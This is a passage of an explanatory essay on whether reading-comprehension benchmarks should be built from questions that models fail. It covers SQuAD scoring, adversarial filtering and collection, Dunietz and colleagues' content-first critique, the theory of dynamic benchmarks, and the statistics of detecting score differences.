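# Should reading-comprehension benchmarks be built from questions that models fail?

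## How reading comprehension is tested and how models came to choose the questions

Researchers test a computer system's reading comprehension by having it answer questions about a given passage. To compare systems, they build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Between 2018 and 2019, systems overtook the human scores on the best-known benchmarks, while still making mistakes that no competent reader would make. Many designers responded by making the tests harder. They ran an existing model on candidate questions and kept the ones it got wrong.

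Researchers disagree about whether to build benchmarks from questions that models fail. Defenders point out that a benchmark can't measure further improvement once every system scores well on it. Critics, especially Jesse Dunietz and colleagues in 2020, answer that difficulty is a weak guide to useful understanding, and that designers should first specify what a reader must grasp from a text.

### A passage, a question and two scores

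Most of this debate assumes a format that comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. The first example in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a short passage on the weather that describes precipitation as a product of the condensation of "atmospheric water vapor that falls under **gravity**". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is the word in bold. To answer it, a reader has to find the right clause and see that "under" indicates a cause here rather than a place.

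Every answer in SQuAD is a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. The system gets no list of options, so it must choose from all the possible spans. This format rules out many questions a teacher might ask, such as why a character lied, but it lets software mark answers by comparing the system's span with the spans that people highlighted.

It does so in two ways. Exact match gives full credit if the answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles, and nothing otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer. Suppose the reference is "New York" and the system answers "New York City". Two of its three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference are in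 the answer, so recall is 1. Then

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

The same answer gets an exact-match score of 0. When a question has several reference answers, the system gets the score for the closest one. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually written as a number out of 100. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so "guilty" would earn an F1 of 0.67 against a reference of "not guilty".

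The choice of score matters more when a dataset's questions are selected by a model's failures, because the score determines what counts as a failure. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid people to write questions that a live model would get wrong, and they used the New York case to explain their scoring rule. Under exact match, a writer could have "beaten" the model just by highlighting one word fewer than it did, so they counted the model as winning whenever its answer had an F1 above 40.

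### SQuAD and the human score

SQuAD contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote up to five questions per paragraph and highlighted the answers. They were asked to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the passage. No model took part, so this is standard collection. SQuAD was almost a hundred times the size of earlier hand-written sets, which made it large enough to train neural networks as well as test them. The best system in the original paper, a fairly simple statistical model, reached an F1 of 51.0, compared with 86.8 for people.

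Models soon closed the gap with people. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.44 and 82.65 on exact match, just above the human score of 82.30 for SQuAD 1.1, the revised version of the dataset, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* quoted Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing calling it the milestone "where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Both systems were still more than two points behind people on F1. A Microsoft system closed that gap too in September 2018, according to Stanford's official leaderboard.

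The human score is a poor standard for comparison, though. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answer to each question against the answers of others, and the suggested pace was 24 seconds a question. Most of the "errors" were differences over how much text to highlight, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The fact-checking charity Full Fact looked into the headlines that month, and its article *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who explains that the human evaluation was there to check the quality of the dataset, "not the humans' abilities". Bowman and Dahl note in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that a trained model also has an advantage over the crowdworkers, because it can learn from the training questions how people typically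 answer and so predict the usual answer better than any one person does.

### Shortcuts

The systems could also answer questions by using shortcuts, which are surface patterns that yield right answers without the intended understanding. One shortcut in SQuAD was word overlap, since the sentence that shares the most words with the question often contains the answer. Another was answer type. If a question begins with "when" and the paragraph mentions a single date, a system can choose that date with little understanding of the paragraph. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, defend using questions to test comprehension but call such cues the approach's main pitfall.

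Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept SQuAD's questions unchanged and added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picked a false answer, "Central Park", from a fixed list and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. A careful reader can ignore the added sentence because it is about something else.

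The added sentence lowered the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from the procedure, which tried up to five sentences per question and kept the one that produced the worst answer. With a single sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen systems scored between 30 and 56. So the systems had trouble telling a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares words with it, a weakness that ordinary SQuAD scores had not shown.

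It is less clear how serious the fault was. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) report that models trained on similar doctored passages are not easily fooled by them, which suggests that the training questions were partly to blame. They trace part of the problem to SQuAD's guarantee that each passage contains the answer, which lets a system pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking whether the text supports it.

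SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable and made sure that the passage contained a tempting wrong answer to each. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A type of model that scored 85.8 on the old version scored 66.3 on the new one, where people scored 89.5. Nine months later, in March 2019, a system on Stanford's leaderboard passed the human score on both of the benchmark's measures.

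The best results on that leaderboard, from 2021, are F1 scores of 95.7 on version 1.1 and 93.2 on version 2.0. In April 2026, the results aggregator Wizwand listed a top score of about 96 for version 1.1. These scores may understate how well current language models perform. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that many answers that lose points under exact match and F1 are accepted as correct by another language model acting as judge.

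### Letting a model choose the questions

A benchmark in this state has lost its headroom, the gap between current scores and the best achievable score that leaves room to show improvement. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, had already repeated an old rule of the field that a test should be neither too easy nor too hard for current technology, since at either extreme all systems score alike and the test cannot tell them apart. SQuAD 2.0 was an attempt to restore the gap by hand, and it lasted less than a year. Using a model to find the hard questions promised a method that designers could repeat whenever systems improved. *HellaSwag* (2019) explicitly proposed this approach and called for benchmarks that evolve along with the best models.

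Adversarial selection means building a dataset from questions that an existing model, the adversary model, fails. Bartolo and colleagues separate two forms of it. In adversarial filtering, designers run the adversary on a finished pool of questions and remove those that are easy for it. In adversarial collection, people write questions while the adversary answers live, and only, or mainly, the questions it fails enter the dataset or earn a reward. Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" for both forms, which can confuse someone reading both papers. In collection, a writer who sees the model fail can aim the next question at the same weakness, while filtering can only select from existing questions.

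SWAG is an early example of filtering. Strictly it tests common sense and not reading comprehension: the system sees the start of a video caption and picks the most likely of four endings. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, took the true ending from the video's real caption and had a language model write 1,023 false ones for each item. They then ran a loop:

1. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
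2. Train a group of simple classifiers on the training part to tell true endings from false ones.
3. In the test part, replace false endings that the classifiers easily spot with others from the pool that they find more convincing.
4. Split the items afresh and repeat.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice, and their accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. Human checkers then removed endings that made no sense or were as good as the true one. On the finished dataset, people scored 88 percent and the best models tested scored below 60 percent. This filter replaced wrong options and kept the question, while other procedures, such as the later AFLite algorithm, drop whole items.

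Zellers and colleagues also give a definition of what the loop is after. Let f₋ᵢ be a model trained on every item in the dataset except item i, and let L be its error on the item it has not seen. The dataset is adversarial for that kind of model if the average

I = (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f₋ᵢ, item i)

is high. This is a demanding standard, since the model may train on questions of exactly the same sort and must still do badly.

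Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) built the reading-comprehension dataset DROP by asking crowdworkers for questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The collection was adversarial because workers could submit only questions that BiDAF, a neural model from 2016, got wrong. BiDAF was one of the models that Jia and Liang had fooled. It was already out of date, and the team chose it partly because it was easy to run. One passage says that a painting sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million. When asked how many dollars above the estimate that was, BiDAF answered "$16.3 million". The best system in the paper reached an F1 of 47.0 on DROP, against 96.4 for people.

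Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) built *Quoref* in the same way. It tests coreference, such as working out that "her mother" in one sentence refers to Hippolyta in the sentence before. The adversary was BERT, a Google language model, which the team had trained on SQuAD. The best system scored 70.5 and people scored 93.4.

By construction, the SQuAD-trained BERT would have scored zero on Quoref. But when Dasigi and colleagues trained the same model on Quoref's own questions, it reached 66.4, so much of the difficulty was specific to the SQuAD-trained copy. BERT may already have been able to resolve references, which SQuAD had never required. Or it may have learned new shortcuts from Quoref, since screening questions against a model removes the shortcuts that model uses but can leave others. There is some evidence of such shortcuts. Of the questions the retrained model got right, 51 percent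 had as their answer the first or most frequently named entity in the paragraph, against 12 percent of those it got wrong. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later found that the scores of leading Quoref systems drop considerably on a new set of questions with fewer such biases.

Both teams first decided what skill they wanted to test, told the writers, and used the model to block questions that gave the answer away. Benchmark builders can therefore decide what to ask and still select questions adversarially. The sharper dispute is over benchmarks whose questions are chosen mainly because models fail them.

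### Training, testing and diagnosis

Arguments about adversarial selection often fail to distinguish three uses of the questions it produces, partly because one dataset can serve several of them. DROP's 96,567 questions all came through the same procedure and were then split randomly by passage, with about 80 percent for training and the rest for development and testing. Bartolo and colleagues' questions, now known as AdversarialQA, have a similar split.

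Questions that models fail are good training data if a model trained on them does better on other questions, including ordinary ones. It doesn't matter much if they overrepresent some types of question, because a developer can mix them with standard material.

Being lopsided is a serious fault in a test set because it can reduce validity, the degree to which a better score is evidence of better ability at the task the benchmark names. Bowman and Dahl distinguish the task, which is the skill researchers care about, from the benchmark, which is one concrete attempt to measure it. If selection removes every question the adversary could already answer, the remaining questions may cover the task poorly, however useful they are for training.

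Diagnosis requires less coverage than either. Jia and Liang added sentences to passages to test whether the systems of 2017 relied on word overlap, and the method worked well for that purpose. The same sentences would have made a poor permanent benchmark, because training on similar ones easily removes the effect. They also could not show how often the weakness causes wrong answers on ordinary text, which has no deliberately added decoys.

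Evidence about one use of adversarial questions therefore does not settle whether they suit another. They may improve training in an experiment but rank systems unfairly when used as a test. Even if they are proven to make an unfair test, they can be used to look for faults. Bowman and Dahl oppose adversarially built benchmarks but still see a place for diagnostic sets aimed at particular failures, and for periodic contests, held alongside a conventional benchmark, in which people try to find questions that defeat each of several systems.

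## The argument that difficulty is a weak guide to useful understanding

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, accept that asking questions can be a fine way to test whether a system has understood a text. They object to how designers decide what to ask. The six authors worked at Elemental Cognition, a company trying to build software that reads and reasons, and they judged benchmarks by what the resulting systems could be used for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

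1. Comprehension tests are a means to an end, which is software that does something useful with what it reads.
2. Each kind of application needs the software to grasp particular content, meaning information that a text expresses, implies or relies on.
3. The difficulty of a question is weak evidence that any application needs the answer.
4. So a designer who picks questions for their difficulty has little assurance that a high-scoring system understands what an application needs.

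"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" compares the field to a would-be sprinter who looks around a gym and copies "any exercises that look hard". Some of those exercises may train the right muscles, but the athlete can't tell which ones because they have never worked out what sprinting requires.

Dunietz made this case to a wider public in July 2020, in MIT Technology Review's *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal*. He describes a cycle in which researchers publish trickier questions, bigger neural networks soon score well on them, and everyone moves on to the next dataset, with little sign that real tools have improved. A person who reads a passage, he writes, builds a mental model of the places, people and events in it, and can use that model to fill in details or work out what would have happened if something had gone differently.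 Dunietz argues that if research assistants and legal tools need such a model, tests should check for it systematically, however the software works inside. He also wrote that the models of 2020 were "nowhere close" to this kind of comprehension, but his argument about how to design tests doesn't depend on that judgment.

The 2020 paper gives two examples of applications that need particular content. In the first, a hunter has broken his wrist after stepping on a crumbling stone wall on private land, and wants $10,000 from the landowner in exchange for not suing. Legal software that assesses the threat has to identify where the hunter was when he fell, where the boundary sign stood, whether he has already sued, and why he might claim not to have seen the sign. "Where was the hunter when he broke his wrist?" is an easy question, but much of the case depends on the answer. In the second, a doctor's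 note describes a breast cancer patient who tried three hormone drugs and gave up each because of side effects, then went back to the last one and had to stop again. A later doctor who wonders why she isn't on the standard treatment needs that chain of events, and so does a company recruiting for a trial of a milder drug.

These examples make a good case that easy questions can matter. They are weaker evidence that difficulty and usefulness are mostly unrelated, and Dunietz and colleagues don't measure how often hard questions are useful. They argue from principle that an application needs certain facts, and that it makes no difference to the user whether the software took no steps of inference or seven to reach them.

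### Where questions come from

To show that designers neglect content, Dunietz and colleagues review existing datasets, which they group by the source of the questions.

Most datasets use questions that people write specifically for them. Writers who get little guidance tend to produce simple questions that a system can answer by matching words, as many of SQuAD's writers did. Designers have tried to prevent this in many ways. Some show the writer a different account of the same events, so that the question's wording won't match the passage. Others ask for questions that draw on several sentences (MultiRC), take several steps (HotpotQA) or need common sense (Cosmos QA), and a few, including DROP and Quoref, screen questions against a model. Dunietz and colleagues think these designers have misread the original problem, and that "difficulty is a weak proxy for utility". In their view, easy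 questions were inadequate because a system that could answer only those wouldn't be much use, and making the questions harder doesn't ensure that they become more useful.

Other designers collect questions that people have asked on search engines (BoolQ, MS MARCO) or Reddit (ELI5), then look for documents that answer them. This data is well suited to building a system that answers common queries. It is an incomplete test of reading because the designers find the passage after the question, so the question may concern only one sentence of a long document and leave the rest untested.

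Benchmark questions also come from exams and quizzes written for people. RACE takes its questions from English materials for Chinese school students, and ARC takes them from standardised science tests. Examiners don't test what they can assume every student knows, but a machine may lack much of that knowledge.

Finally, a program can generate the questions. Dunietz and colleagues think this could work well if the program were based on a sensible account of what matters. In practice, CNN/Daily Mail and ReCoRD blank out names in sentences from or about news stories, so they test whatever happens to involve a name. WikiHop chains together facts from a database, which holds only some of what the documents contain. The dataset closest to their proposal is bAbI, in which a simple simulation moves characters around and generates questions about time, position and motive. But its texts are unrealistically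 simple, and it was not designed with an application in mind.

One complaint about three of the four sources is that people rarely ask about what seems obvious to them. This does no harm when the readers are human, because a pupil who can explain why a character lied surely also knows that the character can't be in two places at once. But a system may explain the lie correctly from some pattern in the wording without understanding that a person can only be in one place at a time. Because nobody thinks to ask about that, the gap stays hidden until an application depends on it. Dunietz and colleagues conclude that designers must list such facts deliberately.

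In all four groups in the review, hardly any designer began by stating what a reader should take from the passage. Pursuing hard questions is one way to skip that step, but designers also skipped it when they weren't seeking difficulty. Nobody chose search queries for being hard, and school exams contain plenty of easy questions.

### A template for stories

Dunietz and colleagues propose that designers start by picking a class of texts, deciding what any competent reader should get from a text of that kind, and writing it down as a template of understanding. The template is a set of question patterns that someone can fill in with the people, things and events of a given passage. The answers are the minimum that a system should understand.

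They chose stories, and preferably fictional ones. Patient histories, customer complaints, intelligence reports and witness accounts are all narratives, so a system that understands stories has many possible uses. Invented stories have the advantage that a system can't look up what happened. The template has four groups of questions:

- **Spatial:** where people and things are over the course of the story, how they are positioned relative to each other, and where events take place.
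- **Temporal:** what happens, in what order, and during which part of the story each state of affairs holds.
- **Causal:** how events and states lead mechanically to other events and states.
- **Motivational:** how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act.

The list comes from a psychology paper, *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Zwaan, Langston and Graesser, 1995). It proposed that readers build their picture of a story out of events, which they connect in memory along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality. According to the review *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, readers fit the event in each new clause in with those already in mind. The more the new event has in common with them, such as the same place, person or goal, the easier it should be to process.

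Dunietz and colleagues credit this research with four elements, but the model has five. They omit the protagonist, or who is involved. They say they left out a separate category for "who did what to whom" because a system would need that information to answer the other questions anyway. That is plausible, though it means the template tests one of its source's dimensions only indirectly. Software users may also need different information from what human readers keep track of. Dunietz and colleagues expect the two to coincide for stories. The examples of the hunter and the cancer patient make that believable, but two examples written to illustrate the template can't establish it.

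The paper applies the template to a fragment of a story about a dog called Rover. It is raining. Allie arrives, and Rover runs out of the door. He barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in. An annotator's answers, which the authors call a record of understanding, include these:

- Rover is in the yard from the time he runs out until he runs back in, and then in the house until the end.
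- Allie arrives just before Rover goes out, and it is still raining when the story ends.
- Rover runs inside because that will put him inside, because he won't get rained on there, and because he would rather not get rained on.

Each part of the last answer needs its own support. Running inside will put Rover inside because he is outside now and because running to a place gets you there. He will stay dry there because rain falls on things outdoors and usually not on things indoors. He would rather stay dry because most dogs would.

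People accept many kinds of answers to a "why" question, so the paper also defines what counts as one. It treats every such question as a contrast, such as why Rover ran inside rather than staying where he was. The answer is a chain that compares what happened with what would have happened if the root cause had been different. In a mechanical case, a plant looks brown rather than green because it is unhealthy rather than healthy, and it is unhealthy because it gets little light rather than a lot. A chain for a motive ends in a preference instead of an event, because Rover acts for the result he expects.

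Few people would think to test a reader on the fact that running to a place gets you there. SQuAD's format wouldn't allow it anyway, because its answers must be words copied from the passage. A natural SQuAD question about Rover would be "What did Rover do when he felt the rain?", and a system could find "barked" by matching the question to the rest of the sentence in the passage.

### Whether designers can list what matters

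Bowman and Dahl say that experts who write tests themselves tend to concentrate on the phenomena their own field already studies. Dunietz and colleagues avoid this by borrowing a list from outside the field. Bowman and Dahl consider that approach worth pursuing, but they doubt that suitable lists will exist for most language tasks, or that the lists will be broad and thorough enough to turn straight into datasets.

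The lists made so far give some support to this doubt. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, mention several. Two deal only with elementary science, one has 13 skills and another has eight types of question. Their own proposal draws on the same tradition in psychology as the template does, but organises it differently. They distinguish the wording of a text, the individual statements in it, and the "situation model", a coherent picture of everything it describes. If a princess in a story climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, a reader can answer "Who climbed out of the castle?" from the wording alone, but needs the situation model to answer "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" They say they don't mean to give an exhaustive set of definitions. A designer therefore has several reasonable lists and no agreed way to choose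 between them.

Dunietz and colleagues have a partial answer, because they offer their template only as a minimum. It omits a story's message, its similarity to other stories, and most questions about counting. But its items can be worth testing even if the list is incomplete. A system that can't tell whether Rover is in the house hasn't understood the story, whatever else the template should include.

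But a minimum is better at exposing failure than at confirming success, because a system that passes could still miss everything the template leaves out. Bowman and Dahl want a general benchmark to test the full range of skills its task requires, which a minimum is not meant to do.

This answer also doesn't help with texts for which nobody knows the minimum. Stories were chosen partly because psychologists had already studied what readers take from them. It is much less clear what a template for a physics paper or a poem should contain. Sometimes the application determines this. In the hunter's case, the law on trespass and liability determines which facts matter, and a designer could work from that without any theory of reading. This approach works well for a legal tool but helps less with a general benchmark, which has no single application to work from.

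### How much of this applies to adversarial selection

Dunietz and colleagues only briefly criticise the screening of questions against a model, in a list of ways to make tests harder. They mostly criticise datasets whose designers judged for themselves that questions requiring several steps, common sense or arithmetic would be difficult.

This matters because the questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for a model. The complaint about obvious facts applies most strongly to designers who trust their own sense of what is tricky. In adversarial collection, the writer sees a model's answers. If they imply that Rover is still in the yard at the end, the writer can notice this and ask about it, even if the question would seem silly to a person. Adversarial filtering doesn't give the writer this chance. Dunietz remarks in his essay that a researcher can usually stump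 a leading system within a few tries, and that probing the system's model of the world is a reliable way to do it. Working against a live model may therefore reveal some of the gaps that he worries about.

Even when question writers work with a live model, nothing makes them cover a story thoroughly. Someone paid to fool the model has a reason to repeat whatever trick works and can ignore the rest of the passage. The central complaint still applies, because the writer learns what the model gets wrong but not whether anyone needs it to get those questions right.

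Designers could also combine the two approaches by deciding the content first and then using a model to remove questions that a system can answer by a shortcut. Sugawara and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want tests to rest on an account of human comprehension, and they suggest filtering as one way to remove such questions.

Dunietz's later essay for the OECD, *Machine reading*, gives a reason to want that second step. Dunietz warns that tasks which seem to need deep comprehension may be solvable by shallow methods. To learn which biomarkers indicate adenomas, a researcher might use background knowledge to find a paragraph on "pituitary tumours". Software might succeed just by looking for sentences whose words often appear alongside "biomarkers" and "adenomas". The question is useful and the answer is right, but counting it as evidence of comprehension would be a mistake,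 and specifying a benchmark's content doesn't prevent that.

The 2020 paper still uses difficulty, conceding that "our argument would be moot" if existing systems did well on the template, and it reports a small pilot in which a leading model of the time did badly. Unlike adversarial selection, which uses difficulty to choose questions, the paper starts from what is worth asking and then checks whether systems can already do it.

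### A weak guide compared with no guide

A designer might reply that a weak guide is better than none. Dunietz and colleagues partly agree, saying that the usual ways of making questions harder may lead writers to a different set of questions, some of them useful. That could be better than giving writers no guidance. Their argument shows that designing for difficulty is incomplete, but showing that it is the worse choice would require comparing it with a workable alternative.

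Benchmarks with different kinds of questions can rank models in a similar order. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 question-answering approaches, published between 2016 and 2020, on each of 32 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks agree on the order of every pair of approaches and −1 if they disagree on every pair. SQuAD and HotpotQA had a τ of 0.92, so they agreed on about 96 percent of pairs, although HotpotQA was designed to require several steps of reasoning. SQuAD and DROP, which includes arithmetic, had a τ of 0.77, or agreement on almost 90 percent of pairs.

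If benchmarks with such different content mostly rank the same approaches highest, a researcher who wants to know which of two approaches is better may not need exactly the right questions. This is the best evidence for the reply, but another of the study's benchmarks shows its limits. Liu and colleagues made passages of 150 randomly drawn words and produced questions by garbling the words around the answer. Older approaches, which weren't pretrained on large amounts of text, ranked much the same on this nonsense as on SQuAD. A test can therefore give similar rankings to other tests and still measure nothing that anyone would call understanding. Dunietz and colleagues are worried about whether a high-scoring system is any use, and agreement between rankings doesn't show whether it is. Liu and colleagues also retrained every model for each benchmark. They note that a model trained only on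 SQuAD does poorly on other benchmarks, which is closer to the situation of someone using a finished product.

The study provides little evidence about content-first tests. The only dataset in it that resembles one is bAbI, and its rankings did not match those of the other datasets. But most approaches scored either almost perfectly or close to chance on the bAbI tasks, so there was little to rank. ReCoRD shows a drawback of selecting questions by model failure. Its makers removed every question that a strong older model answered correctly. Its rankings matched SQuAD's for approaches better than that model but not for weaker ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the filtering is the reason.

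Scores on newer benchmarks, including those for coding, mathematics and science, also rise and fall together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI of benchmarks created since 2023, reports that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. It offers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves performance on every task. In that case, almost any hard test would be a fair guide to usefulness, and the third step of the 2020 argument would be doubtful. Alternatively, developers may be working separately on each skill that customers want. A high score on one kind of task would then be weak evidence of ability on a kind that nobody has worked on, and the choice of content would matter as much as Dunietz and colleagues say.

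The analysis leans slightly towards separate skills because Anthropic's Claude models stood out at carrying out tasks on a computer but not at vision or advanced mathematics, though it calls this weak evidence. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still listed the reason for the correlation as an open question.

Gregory Burnham, the second author of the 2020 paper, now leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team. In Epoch's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he recalls the paper as a complaint that people weren't trying "even a little" to match benchmarks to the tasks they cared about. He thinks the situation was much worse then, and that the major benchmarks have since moved towards tasks that matter. Tests built on quirks, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", are now mostly side projects.

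He also thinks better of some of the older tests than he did in the paper. One of them is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns that a reader has to resolve with knowledge of the world. In 2020 he and his co-authors listed it among the datasets that test a difficult form of reasoning without considering what applications need. He now thinks that systems mastering it was probably a meaningful sign that people would soon be able to talk to computers. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there.

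Burnham still values difficulty, but he puts usefulness first. He advises taking a task you would want an AI system to do for practical reasons and spending half a day trying to get the system to do it. If it can't, the task could be the basis for a benchmark.

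## The case for hard questions and the case against letting a model pick them

Dunietz and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for their content. Defenders of adversarial selection object instead that the tests stay fixed while the systems improve, and they would prefer a test that changes whenever the systems do.

### A test that moves with the models

The fullest version of this case comes from Dynabench, a website where people write questions or sentences that a current model gets wrong. Facebook's AI lab announced it in September 2020. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues explain how it works and answer its critics in *Dynabench* (2021).

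Their first complaint is that fixed tests quickly stop being useful. The researchers who introduced GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the time. Systems saturated it within a year and soon outscored people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Yet the same systems failed on simple examples and in real use. In the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (2022), Kiela said that either "we are done" or "we have a measurement problem".

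Fixed tests also contain shortcuts, as SQuAD did. When everyone tunes systems to the same questions for years, a method that suits the quirks of that dataset can beat a generally better one. Bowman and Dahl, who oppose the Dynabench approach, quote the phrase "researchers overfit on benchmarks" from its website and agree that such worries are justified.

Dynabench's question-answering task keeps SQuAD's format but uses adversarial collection, and other people check that each question is sound. After each round, the organisers train a new model on the questions collected so far and start again, so if a developer fixes one weakness, the writers look for another. The first round used the questions that Bartolo and colleagues had gathered for *Beat the AI*. In the second, writers tried to come up with questions that would defeat RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, which had been trained on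 those questions and on SQuAD.

By 2021 the task had 36,406 examples, and the models had given confirmed wrong answers to about 34 percent of them. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argued that how easily people fool a system is a better sign of its quality than its score on a fixed test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that later took over the platform, counted more than 500,000 contributed examples across all its tasks.

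Kiela and colleagues also defend the focus on failures directly, saying that a system's average performance is "much less interesting" than its worst case, which is what matters if people rely on it in critical settings. This argument is strongest when people are trying to defeat the system. One of Dynabench's first four tasks was detecting hate speech, and people who post it may well try to get past a filter. Over four rounds the detection models became harder to fool, and the last one scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests from a separate project.

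The argument is weaker for reading comprehension, because nobody writes a patient's notes to confuse the software that reads them. After many attempts, a paid writer may find a question that would never come up in a hospital, and may miss failures that happen there every day because they are too dull to think of. So a designer who cares about the worst case still has to specify which cases count.

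### What repeated rounds can achieve

Old weaknesses can return when a test keeps changing, because question writers concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses and developers forget the earlier ones. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on all previous rounds as well as the newest. With that precaution, they expect that "any model biases will be fixed in the limit" as writers exploit one weakness after another.

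Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, examined this hope mathematically. In their basic model, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a model on the current mix of examples. It gets at most a small share of the mix wrong, which they call ε.
2. Annotators find all the examples, out of everything of interest, that the model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these failures in equal parts with the original examples and the failures from each earlier round.

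At the end, all the models vote on each example and the majority decides.

Suppose ε is 5 percent and the original examples are representative. The first model fails on 5 percent of examples. These failures make up half of the second mix, so a second model that gets 5 percent of the mix wrong can miss at most 10 percent of the first model's failures. So both models fail on at most 10 percent of 5 percent, or 0.5 percent, of all examples. The same reasoning limits how often the third model shares a mistake with either of the others. A majority of three is wrong only where at least two of them are, so its error is at most a fixed multiple of ε², which is a real improvement on ε when ε is small.

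The guarantee stops improving after three rounds. For any larger number of rounds, and however the organisers weight the mix, Shirali and colleagues can construct a case in which later models lose what earlier ones had learned and the vote still has an error of at least ε²/8. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often progress stalls. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from Hardt's group, accordingly says that progress "can stall".

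To see whether stalling is common, they simulated the process on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small images) and SNLI (sentence pairs). They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and then repeatedly trained new models, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In 100 runs on the images and 50 on the sentences, the error of the models' majority vote levelled off above zero. But the models were small, and no person wrote new examples.

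Wrong or disputed answers make matters worse. Suppose 10 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions have random answers, and a model gets 98 percent of the others right. It will miss about half of the random ones, which is 5 percent of the whole set, but its real mistakes will make up only 1.8 percent. Almost three quarters of its "failures" are then faults in the answer key. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which such examples come to make up a substantial share of the mix. Dynabench has other people check the examples, which should remove some of the bad ones, but the theory doesn't include that step.

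The organisers can reduce the error further, to a multiple of ε³, by running the three-round process three times. Each run starts from a mix that includes the failures of the previous runs' combined models. This takes nine rounds of annotation in a strict order, and Shirali and colleagues doubt that anyone could extend the design much further in practice.

They generously assume that annotators find every failure and that data is unlimited. Real annotators find only the failures they think of, so the three-round guarantee is less secure than it looks. The theory also assumes a fixed collection of everything of interest, a specification that Dunietz and colleagues say most designers never write. Finally, the theory concerns whether a benchmark leads developers to build better models, but a benchmark could do that and still rank the models unfairly.

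### How many questions it takes to see a difference

Hard questions also have a purely statistical use, which is to help a benchmark distinguish between strong models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the leading models apart. It adds that this isn't always bad, since saturating a valid benchmark means that models have solved the task. Even so, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, had to leave out four because their scores had too little room to rise.

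Bowman and Dahl illustrate the problem with two improvements, one from 80 to 81 percent and the other from 98 to 98.1 percent. Each removes 5 percent of the remaining errors. They say that a few thousand questions are enough to detect the first, but that the second needs "two orders of magnitude" more data.

The numbers depend on how sure a researcher wants to be. A common convention accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference between two equally good systems, and asks for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. If the two systems have true accuracies p and q and each answers its own random set of questions, each set needs about

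n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the two conventions. Distinguishing 80 percent from 81 percent therefore takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.154) / 0.01², or about 24,600 questions.

Benchmarks normally give every system the same questions, which is more efficient. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. What matters is d, the share of questions that only one of them gets right:

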